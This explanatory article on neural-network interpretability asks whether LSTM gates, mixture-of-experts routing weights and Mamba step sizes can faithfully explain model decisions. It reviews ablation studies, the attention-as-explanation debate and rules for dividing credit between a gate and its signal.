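# Gates and Routers as Explanations of Neural Network Decisions

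## What are gates and routers, and when would they explain a decision?

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, such as the next word of a text or the classification of a film review. It represents the input as lists of numbers (vectors), multiplies them by numbers fixed during training (weights), adds up the results, and applies simple nonlinear functions to them. It repeats these steps layer after layer until it produces the output. Most of the intermediate numbers have no obvious meaning, but a few have a purpose that the designers could state in advance. Among these are control signals, which the network computes from its input and uses to scale, keep, block or direct other information.

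Gates and routers both produce control signals. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text in order and keeps a memory as it goes, gates set how much the memory stores and forgets at each word. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks the few that process each token (a word or piece of a word). Mamba, a newer kind of network that also keeps a running memory, has a step size that sets how strongly each token enters memory and how much older content fades.

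LSTMs were the usual choice for language processing until transformers replaced them. Routers and step sizes are in current use, sometimes in the same model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model of the same name that has Mamba layers and a router that chooses 6 of 128 experts for each token, so only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters are active at a time. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses the same design. These models use Mamba layers because the attention layers of a transformer need a store that grows with the text, while a Mamba layer's memory stays the same size (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

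A control signal can sometimes be correctly read as a reason for a network's decision, depending largely on where it enters the calculation and what it multiplies. Such readings come easily because control signals are simple to print out and have a stated job. For example, a forget gate that drops to zero at a full stop seems to clear the network's memory for the next sentence, and an expert that receives mostly Python code seems to specialize in programming.

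### The gates of an LSTM

At each step $t$ an LSTM combines three vectors: $x_t$, which stands for the current token; $h_{t-1}$, the network's own output from the step before; and $c_{t-1}$, the memory cell. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write the update as six equations:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_{ch}h_{t-1} + W_{cx}x_t + b_c)$$
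$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ih}h_{t-1} + W_{ix}x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fh}h_{t-1} + W_{fx}x_t + b_f)$$
$$c_t = i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t + f_t \circ c_{t-1}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_{oh}h_{t-1} + W_{ox}x_t + b_o)$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

Training sets the values of every $W$ and $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

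The first line computes the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, which is the new content that could be added to memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets what fraction of each candidate entry goes into memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each old entry stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory goes into the output. If the input and forget gates are both 1, the cell adds the candidate to the old memory. If the input gate is 1 and the forget gate is 0, it replaces the old memory with the candidate. If the input gate is 0 and the forget gate is 1, the memory stays unchanged at that token.

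Each of these gates is a vector. A cell with 500 entries has 1,500 gate values at every token, so a single value for "the forget gate" is an average or a selection of its entries. The gates depend on $h_{t-1}$ as well as $x_t$, so the same word can open a gate in one sentence and close it in another. Over many steps, products of gates become the weights in a sum over all earlier candidates.

### The router of a mixture-of-experts model

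An MoE layer takes in a hidden state $x$, the vector that represents one token at that depth of the network. The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form, which in slightly changed notation is:

$$s(x) = W_r\,x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j(x)}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

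The matrix turns the hidden state into one score $s_i$ per expert. The softmax, the fraction in the middle, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer then runs only the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$, each multiplied by its routing weight $g_i$.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts never run. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this sparse kind of layer, discards the low scores before the softmax, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 instead. The weights are relative in both cases, so adding 10 to all four scores would not change them. A weight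 of 0.64 means that the first expert scored higher than the others on this token, which can happen even if none of the four suits the token well.

When Shazeer and colleagues trained routers, the routers settled on the same few experts for everything, a problem that matters for every later attempt to interpret a router. The imbalance grows because favoured experts get more training, improve faster, and so receive still more tokens. Load balancing counters this by pushing the router during training to spread tokens evenly over the experts. Shazeer and colleagues summed each expert's routing weights over a batch of examples and added a penalty that grows as those sums become unequal. The sums can be equal even when one expert receives a few tokens with large weights and another receives many tokens with small ones, so they added a second penalty for unequal token counts.

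*A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual balancing penalty as $N \sum_i D_i P_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts, $D_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when traffic and probabilities are perfectly even and $N$ when one expert gets all the traffic and probability. Training with this penalty pushes the router both to help predict text well and to keep every expert busy, so a given token may have gone to an expert to balance the load. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), common balancing penalties also made the rows of router weights for different experts nearly three times more similar.

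### Mamba's step size

Mamba belongs to the state-space models, recurrent networks whose memory update is linear. They start from an equation for a state $h$ that changes continuously while an input $x$ pushes on it: $h'(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)$, with an output $y(t) = Ch(t)$. Text arrives in tokens, so the model has to cut time into steps. The step size Δ is the length of one step, in effect how long a token acts on the state:

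$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$
$$\bar{A} = \exp(\Delta A), \qquad \bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}(\exp(\Delta A) - I)\,\Delta B$$

With negative entries in $A$, the factor $\exp(\Delta A)$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the fraction of the old state that survives.

Earlier state-space models used the same Δ, $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every token, so a filler word and a name got identical treatment. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made three of the four depend on the input:

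$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(b + \mathrm{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad B_t = \mathrm{Linear}(x_t), \qquad C_t = \mathrm{Linear}(x_t)$$

Each "Linear" is a separate learned matrix, and softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, keeps Δ positive. A large Δ erases most of the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged. $B_t$ gives finer control over what enters the state, and $C_t$ over what the layer reads from it. $A$ is the same for every token, but it acts only through the product $\Delta A$, so the amount of old state that is kept also varies from token to token.

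Input-dependent parameters greatly improve accuracy on a task called selective copying, in which a model must remember 16 tokens scattered at random through a sequence of 4,096, where the rest are noise. Gu and Dao's plain model reached 18.3% accuracy with fixed parameters and 97.0% with input-dependent ones.

A Mamba block also contains a second component called a gate. In the equations of *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024), the block multiplies the output of the state-space layer by SiLU(Linear(x)), where SiLU(z) = zσ(z) can be well above 1 or slightly below 0. This output gate works within a single token and doesn't affect what that layer keeps in memory. Gu and Dao object that "gating" has come to mean almost any multiplication, and they prefer "selection" for control over memory.

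Their own step size does have a close tie to the older sort of gate, and they prove it in a simple case. Give each channel a memory with one entry, set $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, and write $z$ for the linear function of the token, with the constant $b$ folded in. Then $\Delta = \ln(1 + e^z)$, and the two factors become

$$\bar{A} = e^{-\Delta} = \frac{1}{1 + e^z} = 1 - \sigma(z), \qquad \bar{B} = 1 - e^{-\Delta} = \sigma(z).$$

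With $g_t = \sigma(z)$ the update is

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t,$$

which is a gated recurrence of the LSTM family, and is Theorem 1 of the Mamba paper. For $z = 3$ the step size is about 3.05 and the gate about 0.95, so the token replaces nearly everything. For $z = -3$ both are about 0.05 and the token leaves hardly a trace. One number does the work that an LSTM divides between its input and forget gates, with the consequence that this simple Mamba cannot write strongly without also forgetting.

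In the full model, Δ resembles a gate less closely, because $B_t$ can enlarge or shrink what Δ lets in, and each channel has many memory entries that fade at different rates. Ali and colleagues also write the input factor in a simpler form, $\bar{B} = \Delta B$. In this form the factor can exceed a gate's maximum of 1, so a step size of 3.05 multiplies the token by 3.05 instead of 0.95.

### A number that multiplies content

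Input gates, routing weights and step sizes are all numbers that the network computes and multiplies by some content. An input gate multiplies a candidate value, a routing weight multiplies an expert's output, and a step size multiplies a token being written to memory. The next stage receives the product, so someone who looks only at the gate, weight or step size sees one of its two factors.

At a single token, one entry of an LSTM's memory might have an input gate of 0.9 and a candidate value of 0.02, so the cell writes 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Another entry might have an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate value of 0.9, so the cell writes 0.18. The second write is ten times as large even though its gate is nearly closed, so a heat map of input gates would highlight the wrong entry.

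Work on attention has shown that this happens in real networks. Attention, the central mechanism of transformers, gives each token a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, then multiplies each token's transformed vector by its weight and adds the results. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, an early transformer. Earlier studies had found that BERT puts large attention weights on the separator, a marker token between passages with no content of its own, and that altering those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. For the separator, larger weights went with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the products were small. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them short vectors, which the attention weights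 alone would not have shown. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with vector length but at only 0.06 with attention weight.

Multiplying a gate's signal by the content it gates only partly shows how much that content affected the decision. In an LSTM, a later forget gate near 0 erases the written value whether it was 0.18 or 0.018, and a value that stays in memory may still never reach the output.

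### The dispute over attention

Attention weights have the same form as gates and routing weights, and researchers debated them as explanations first. It had become common to highlight the words with high attention weights and present them as the reasons for a classifier's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for doing this. The weights should agree with independent measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the alternative weights explain it just as well.

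Jain and Wallace tested both mainly on LSTM classifiers with an attention layer on top. They measured a word's importance by the gradient (how sharply the output responds to a small change at that word) and by the effect of deleting the word. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement, attention and gradient agreed at about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and at about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, holding everything else fixed, and in many cases the prediction barely changed. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted *waste* and the new ones highlighted *was*, but the output was the same. Exceptions included hospital notes of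 patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where the decision depended on a few telltale words and moving attention away from them changed it.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.7 on both tasks. They suspected that agreement had been lower because the LSTM mixes information across words, a concern that also applies to gates and routers. An LSTM's vector for the twelfth word also contains information about all the others, so a weight on position twelve is not a weight on the twelfth word alone. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered attention weights in trained classifiers, and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it.

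Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review gave them about 179 weights to vary and only one output number to preserve, so it is not surprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a rival explanation therefore does not refute it.

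Their more lasting contribution was a set of controls. In the first, they forced the attention weights to be uniform and retrained the model. On news classification, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing there and its weights could explain little. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Finally, they passed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905 with the LSTM's own weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions while attending to different words.

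The imitator reproduced the original's predictions almost exactly with quite different attention, and it was a single coherent model rather than the result of a separate search for each text. Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy the weights are to swap, but the reply supports their narrower point that equal predictions do not guarantee equal attention. Trained attention weights are informative about which words matter, but they are not a unique record of how the model reached its answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews later work, including the argument that whether attention explains a decision depends heavily on the task.

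Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that part of the dispute was about the meaning of "explanation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two meanings: an explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They illustrated the danger with a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the program's reasoning.

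A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system works. A test of faithfulness should therefore not involve human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a model is "inherently interpretable", which they treat as a claim to test like any other. This warning is especially relevant to gates and routers, because a part with a readable name and a stated job seems self-explanatory. They expect no method to be faithful everywhere, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on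 which inputs.

### Four claims and the tests they need

The claim that a control signal explains something can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another. For example, an LSTM might have a gate that seems to respond to quotations.

1. **The signal correlates with a human concept.** The gate's value is lower inside quotations than outside.
2. **The signal carries information about the input.** From the gate values alone, one could work out whether the current token lies inside a quotation.
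3. **Changing the signal changes the output.** Force the gate open inside a quotation, and the predicted next word shifts.
4. **The signal suffices to explain the output.** Nothing beyond the gate values is needed to account for the prediction.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. It requires labelled text that wasn't used to choose the gate, and a comparison with simpler explanations, such as the possibility that the gate reacts to the quotation mark and recovers slowly. Among 1,500 gate values, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so an untrained network is also a useful comparison. Lasy and colleagues made such a comparison for routers. They wrote descriptions of what each expert responds to and had a language model use them to predict when the expert would be active. On one model, these descriptions scored 0.49, while descriptions built from simple token counts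 scored 0.30.

The standard tool for testing what information a network holds is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of internal values. A probe can detect information that no single gate shows, because the information may be spread over hundreds of gates. Its score should also be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label and with the score of the same probe on the raw input tokens. A probe that beats both shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a study of how Mamba looks up facts in a text, found layers where a token's relevance to the question could already be decoded from the hidden states but the gates did not yet adequately reflect it.

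Testing whether a signal affects the output requires an intervention. Ablation removes or disables a part, either in the trained model or by training a new model without it, as Levy and colleagues did with LSTM gates. A trained model may fail without a part only because the rest of the model has adapted to it, whereas a retrained model may learn to work without it. Ablating a signal in a trained model also requires choosing a value to replace it, and zero is not neutral. Holding a forget gate at 0 erases the memory, holding it at 1 preserves the memory indefinitely, and holding it at its average removes only the variation from token to token. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of Mamba models, therefore set gates to zero, to one and to their mean, and step sizes to zero and to their median.

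Patching disrupts the network less, because it replaces a value with one that the same network computed on another input. *Beyond State Capacity* ran Mamba on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the entry holding the answer carried a flag marking it as relevant. Accuracy was much higher with the flag. Copying the gate values of just 10 tokens from the flagged run into the unflagged one raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and copying them the other way lowered it. Together, these results are good evidence that the gates affect the answer. Interventions also need baselines, because damage almost anywhere in a network does some harm. For its main Mamba-2 results, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* compared the chosen parts with 30 random draws from the remaining ones.

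Sufficiency is the most demanding test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures for highlighted words that supposedly matter: how much the output changes without them, and how well it is preserved with only them. The equivalent of the second for a control signal is to keep the signal and disturb what it multiplies. Few signals could pass in full. The ten tokens' gates account for most of the difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged prompts, but the model's answer also depends on the content that those gates let through. Even if a signal does pass, others may pass too. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, a second set of parts that had almost no overlap with the first matched or exceeded its effect.

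## How much of an LSTM's work do its gates do?

On several language tasks, an LSTM that can use context only through its gates does about as well as a full one. This is good evidence that the gates are useful, but weaker evidence about what any particular gate value means, because most of it comes from networks that researchers retrained after removing a part.

### Memory as a weighted sum

Levy and colleagues start from the memory update and unroll it. With an empty memory at the start ($c_0 = 0$), the first three steps are:

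$$c_1 = i_1 \circ \tilde{c}_1$$
$$c_2 = i_2 \circ \tilde{c}_2 + f_2 \circ i_1 \circ \tilde{c}_1$$
$$c_3 = i_3 \circ \tilde{c}_3 + f_3 \circ i_2 \circ \tilde{c}_2 + f_3 \circ f_2 \circ i_1 \circ \tilde{c}_1$$

Each step multiplies everything already in memory by the new forget gate and then adds one new term. After $t$ steps the memory is

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t \circ \tilde{c}_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \circ \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k.$$

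The weight on the content from step $j$ is the input gate at that step multiplied by every later forget gate. All of these factors lie between 0 and 1, so the weight does too, and it can only shrink as the text goes on.

If a forget gate stays at 0.95 for 50 steps, only $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$ of the stored value survives, even though 0.95 looks almost fully open. At 0.99, 61% survives, and at 0.90, about half of one percent. These three gate values would have nearly the same colour on a heat map. A single forget gate near 0 anywhere in those 50 steps would also erase the value, whatever the other 49 were. One forget gate reading is therefore weak evidence of whether an earlier word is still in memory, but multiplying all the readings since that word gives the exact fraction that remains.

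Even the full run gives a weight on the candidate $\tilde{c}_j$ rather than on the word at step $j$, because the candidate also depends on earlier words through $h_{j-1}$.

Levy and colleagues call the memory cell a "cousin" of self-attention, but an LSTM gives each token a separate weight for every memory entry, while self-attention gives it a single weight. The LSTM's weights for one entry can also add up to as much as the length of the text, whereas self-attention's add up to 1. Tying the gates together so that $i_t = 1 - f_t$ makes each memory entry a weighted average. Unrolling Mamba's update also gives attention-like weights.

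### Removing the recurrent candidate

A plain recurrent network computes its next state from its previous state and the current token, without gates or a separate memory. Such networks are hard to train on long texts because the training signal from a late error usually fades as it passes back through the steps. A common view was that the LSTM's candidate, which has the form of a plain recurrent network, did the modelling, while the gates and memory cell kept the training signal from fading.

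Levy and colleagues tested this view by retraining simpler versions of the LSTM on four tasks. They measured word prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Higher is better for the other three scores, which are overlap with the correct answer (F1) for question answering, the percentage of words attached and labelled correctly for parsing, and overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

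| Task | Full LSTM | Candidate sees only current token | Same, without output gate | Candidate and gates see only current token | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, medium model (perplexity) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Word prediction, large model (perplexity) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| Question answering, BiDAF system (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
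| Question answering, DrQA system (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing (% correct) | 88.1 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.2 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 26.5 |

Removing the recurrence from the candidate made little difference on any task and slightly improved word prediction on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. The training settings favoured the full LSTM, because earlier work had tuned them for it. The simplified model is also easier to interpret. Each candidate depends on only one token, so the weight $w_j^t$ applies to token $j$ alone.

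The last column is harder to interpret because a plain recurrent network lacks both the gates and the additive memory they control, and the lack of either could explain its poor scores. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, separated the two on the same news text. Their full LSTM reached a perplexity of 81.4 and their plain recurrent network 97.7. An LSTM with a memory cell but no forget gate did worse than both, at 100.8, so the additive memory helped on this text only when the network could also clear it.

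### Removing one gate at a time

*LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) is the largest comparison of LSTM variants. They trained the standard network and eight variants, each with a single change, on three datasets. The networks labelled each short frame of speech with one of 61 sounds, turned pen movements into characters, and predicted the next notes of Bach chorales. To remove a gate, they fixed it at 1 throughout training and testing. They ran 200 trials with random settings for each of the 27 combinations of network and dataset. The 5,400 trials took about 15 years of processor time. They compared the best 10% of trials for each combination, so that a variant would not look bad merely because the standard LSTM's settings did not suit it.

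Removing the forget gate significantly hurt performance on all three datasets. Removing the input or output gate hurt speech and handwriting recognition but had no significant effect on music. Coupling the input and forget gates, so that one is always 1 minus the other, did not significantly hurt performance on any dataset.

Jozefowicz and colleagues found a similar ranking on different tasks. One was arithmetic on numbers of up to eight digits, with random letters scattered among the digits. The full LSTM predicted 89% of the characters correctly. Accuracy fell to 87% without the output gate, 75% without the input gate, and 29% without the forget gate, the same as for a plain recurrent network. On the news text, perplexity rose from 81.4 to 82.3 without the output gate, 85.1 without the input gate, and 100.8 without the forget gate.

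If the forget gate matters most, a network might not need the others. In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) tested this by asking 30 listeners to choose the more natural of two recordings. Listeners preferred the full LSTM to one without a forget gate by 74.3% to 20.3%, but had no significant preference between the full LSTM and a version without an input gate, or between the full LSTM and a version without an output gate. Wu and King then built an LSTM with only a forget gate, using $1 - f_t$ in place of the input gate. Its recurrent layer had half as many parameters as the full LSTM's, and listeners split almost evenly between the two networks (45.3% for the smaller one, 46.5% for the full one).

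van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, simplified the design a little further:

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \circ \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = c_t$$

This network slightly outperformed the full LSTM at recognizing handwritten digits one pixel at a time (99.0% to 98.5%), at the same task with the pixels scrambled (92.5% to 91.0%), and at classifying heartbeats (89.4% to 87.4%). The name "forget-gate-only" is slightly misleading, because the one gate also controls writing, as the step size does in the simple Mamba case. The results therefore show that one number can control both forgetting and writing, but not that a network can do without control over what it writes.

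The gates' starting values mattered a great deal. A forget gate usually begins training near 0.73. Digit images contain runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels, and $0.73^{10}$ is about 0.04, so the memory would keep only about 4% of its content over the shortest of these runs. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby therefore spread the starting values to suit the length of the sequence. The slowest-fading entries began at about 0.9987 and kept 97% of their content over 20 blank pixels. They still expected the full LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, where every input carries information and the network must make a prediction at every step.

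### Why the results differ by task

In some experiments, removing the forget gate helped. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, trained a small LSTM to predict words in all but one chapter of a Harry Potter novel. They then used its memory to predict brain scans of eight people reading the remaining chapter. The brain scan predictions seemed to improve when they retrained the network with its forget gates fixed at 1, and got much worse when they fixed the output gates at 1 instead.

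The score in this experiment measured how closely the predicted scans resembled the real ones, not how well the network predicted or understood the text. Qian and colleagues suggest that reading draws on information from the whole document, so a network that never forgets loses little. One of their baselines supports this. It used only an average of the vectors for all the words read so far, with no recurrent network, and scored 0.82, against 0.86 for the LSTM's memory. An LSTM that cannot forget keeps a running total, which is close to what a network needs to score well here.

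The result is the opposite on a task that requires the network to discard information. In the arithmetic task, digits from a finished sum are useless for the next one, and Jozefowicz and colleagues carried the memory over from one stretch of training text to the next. Without a forget gate, the network can remove old content only by adding a value that cancels it. The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. Felix Gers and colleagues added one in 2000 because the memory could otherwise grow without limit on a continuous stream of input.

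Training choices also affect how much a gate matters. Jozefowicz and colleagues describe the forget gate as relatively unimportant for language modelling. This fits their first set of networks, which predicted 8.9% of words correctly with the gate and 8.8% without it, but not their larger networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off values to prevent memorization), which had a perplexity of 81.4 with the gate and 100.8 without it (lower is better). Dataset size may matter too. Greff and colleagues had only 77 chorales to test on, so they could have missed a modest effect of the input or output gate on music.

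Removing a gate sometimes improves an LSTM for reasons that have little to do with what the gate does. In *"Forget" the Forget Gate* (2021), which used LSTMs to detect unusual events in video, removing the forget gate raised the detection score on one dataset from 75.6 to 87.0, and removing the input gate instead raised it to 85.5. Since the two removals helped about equally, the improvement on this dataset probably came from making the network smaller rather than from losing the forget gate in particular.

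### A constant gate or a changing one

Fixing a forget gate at 1 prevents an LSTM from fading old content and from varying how much it fades at each token. Only the variation could help explain a particular decision, because a gate with the same value at every token cannot indicate which tokens mattered. Later experiments on language models separated the effect of fading from the effect of varying it.

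Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, trained a recurrent language model with a billion parameters. Its perplexity was 57.42 without a forget gate, 4.84 with forget gates that were the same at every token, and 4.14 with forget gates that depended on the token. Most of the improvement came from having the memory fade at all, but the model needed token-dependent gates to beat a transformer of the same size, which scored 4.56.

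*xLSTM* (2024), which modernizes the LSTM for large-scale language modelling, makes a similar comparison with a model of about 400 million parameters. Training broke down when the forget gate was fixed at 1. With constant gates between about 0.95 and 0.998, perplexity was 13.95. Making the forget gate depend on the input lowered it to 13.58, and doing the same for the input gate lowered it further to 13.43.

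Qin and colleagues also report that, in a smaller six-layer model, the median forget-gate value rose from 0.47 in the first layer to 0.98 in the last, partly because their design sets a minimum that increases with depth. A value of 0.5 would be ordinary in the first layer but would erase much more than usual in the last, so gate values should be compared with what is normal for their layer.

### What retraining cannot show

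A retrained network can make up for a missing gate. Suppose an LSTM writes 0.2 to memory by multiplying a candidate of 0.5 by an input gate of 0.4. A network trained without input gates can learn to produce a candidate of 0.2 and write the same value. Its performance would be unchanged, but that wouldn't mean the gate in the original network did nothing. Setting that gate to 1 without retraining would have raised the value written from 0.2 to 0.5.

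A drop in performance after retraining is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the rest of the architecture could not fully replace the gate, at least with the training it received. The gate might have stored useful information, or it might only have kept the memory within a range where training works, as the breakdown in *xLSTM* suggests. In either case, a reader still wouldn't know what a forget gate of 0.3 at a certain word means.

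*Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) gives a direct reason for caution by comparing two LSTMs trained to translate German into English, one in the ordinary way and one with a method that pushes gates towards 0 or 1. Both translated reasonably well. The ordinary LSTM's gate values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and its average input gate was sometimes below 0.5 even for a meaningful word such as "wrong". The other network had high input gates for all words, and its low forget gates fell mostly on function words, punctuation and clause boundaries. Someone reading the second network's gates would find a neat grammatical pattern that is missing from the first network's gates, although both networks do the same job.

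Retraining experiments can therefore answer design questions, such as whether to include an output gate. To learn what the gates do in one trained network, researchers have to intervene in it, for example by switching off single units.

### Dividing credit between a gate and its signal

Another approach, layer-wise relevance propagation, doesn't change the trained network but traces a single prediction back to the words that produced it. It passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each calculation. The total stays the same at each step, apart from small losses, so every word ends up with a share of the score.

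If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, we can easily give them three quarters and one quarter of the credit. Credit for a product has no such natural division. When a gate of 0.2 multiplies a candidate of 0.9 to give 0.18, setting either factor to zero would remove the whole result.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four rules for dividing credit between a gate and its signal. One gives each half. Two divide the credit in proportion to the values that enter the sigmoid and the tanh, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The fourth, "signal-take-all", gives all the credit to the signal, and is the rule Arras and colleagues favour for standard LSTMs.

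Their informal reason is that designers meant gates to control the flow of information and not to be information themselves. They also give a mathematical argument. Write $z_g$ for the value that enters the gate's sigmoid and $z_s$ for the value that enters the signal's tanh, and approximate the credit that reaches the product as

$$R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c,$$

with $c$ a constant. To divide this credit, they compare the actual point with the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the credit vanishes only when $z_s = 0$, and the nearest such point has the same $z_g$ as before. Only the signal differs between the two points, so the signal gets all the credit. The curve of the tanh makes this an approximation, which becomes exact if a straight line replaces the tanh.

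Gates still affect the result under this rule, because they determine the size of each product. Arras and colleagues trace the credit back through the memory of an LSTM whose candidates depend only on the current token. An earlier step's share of the credit is the amount written at that step, times all the forget gates since, times a constant. This is the same term $w_j^t \circ \tilde{c}_j$ as in the weighted sum, so the credit depends on both gate and content.

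Arras and colleagues tested the rules on an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They deleted up to five words per sentence, starting with those given the most credit, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Signal-take-all identified important words about as well as directly measuring the effect of removing each word. The other three rules were hardly better than choosing words at random.

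In a second test, Arras and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. They trained tiny LSTMs, with one memory cell and 17 parameters, to add or subtract two numbers hidden among distractors. For addition, the credit from signal-take-all correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers, while the correlations with the equal split were only 0.29 and 0.51. Subtraction was harder because the network had to remember which number came first. Signal-take-all still gave nearly correct results, while blanking out each number in turn put only about a quarter of the credit on the two numbers that mattered. But signal-take-all did worse when the LSTMs had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that these larger networks used their gates to store the numbers, which would break the assumption behind the rule.

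Such a failure appears in a simple game where a player moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the record of a game. The network stored the fact that the player had the moneybag and used that fact to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave credit to the coins and none to the moneybag, although no coin would have counted without it. Rules that sent some credit through the gate did detect the moneybag, but these included the equal split and the proportional rule that had done so badly on film reviews. The best rule depends on whether a network's gates only scale content or also carry a condition of their own, so a user who doesn't know what the gates do can't tell which rule to trust.

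Arras and colleagues therefore propose changing the LSTM to make credit easier to trace:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$c_t = i_t \circ z_t + c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the candidate, $y_t$ is the output, and $a_g$ and $a_h$ are fixed positive numbers. The forget gate is always 1, so credit does not fade with distance. The candidate is always positive, so earlier and later contributions cannot cancel each other out. New input enters only through the candidate, and the input gate depends only on what the network has already stored. There is no output gate that could hide a contribution and reveal it later. Because the memory can only grow, training starts with negative values of $b_z$ and $b_i$ to keep the growth slow.

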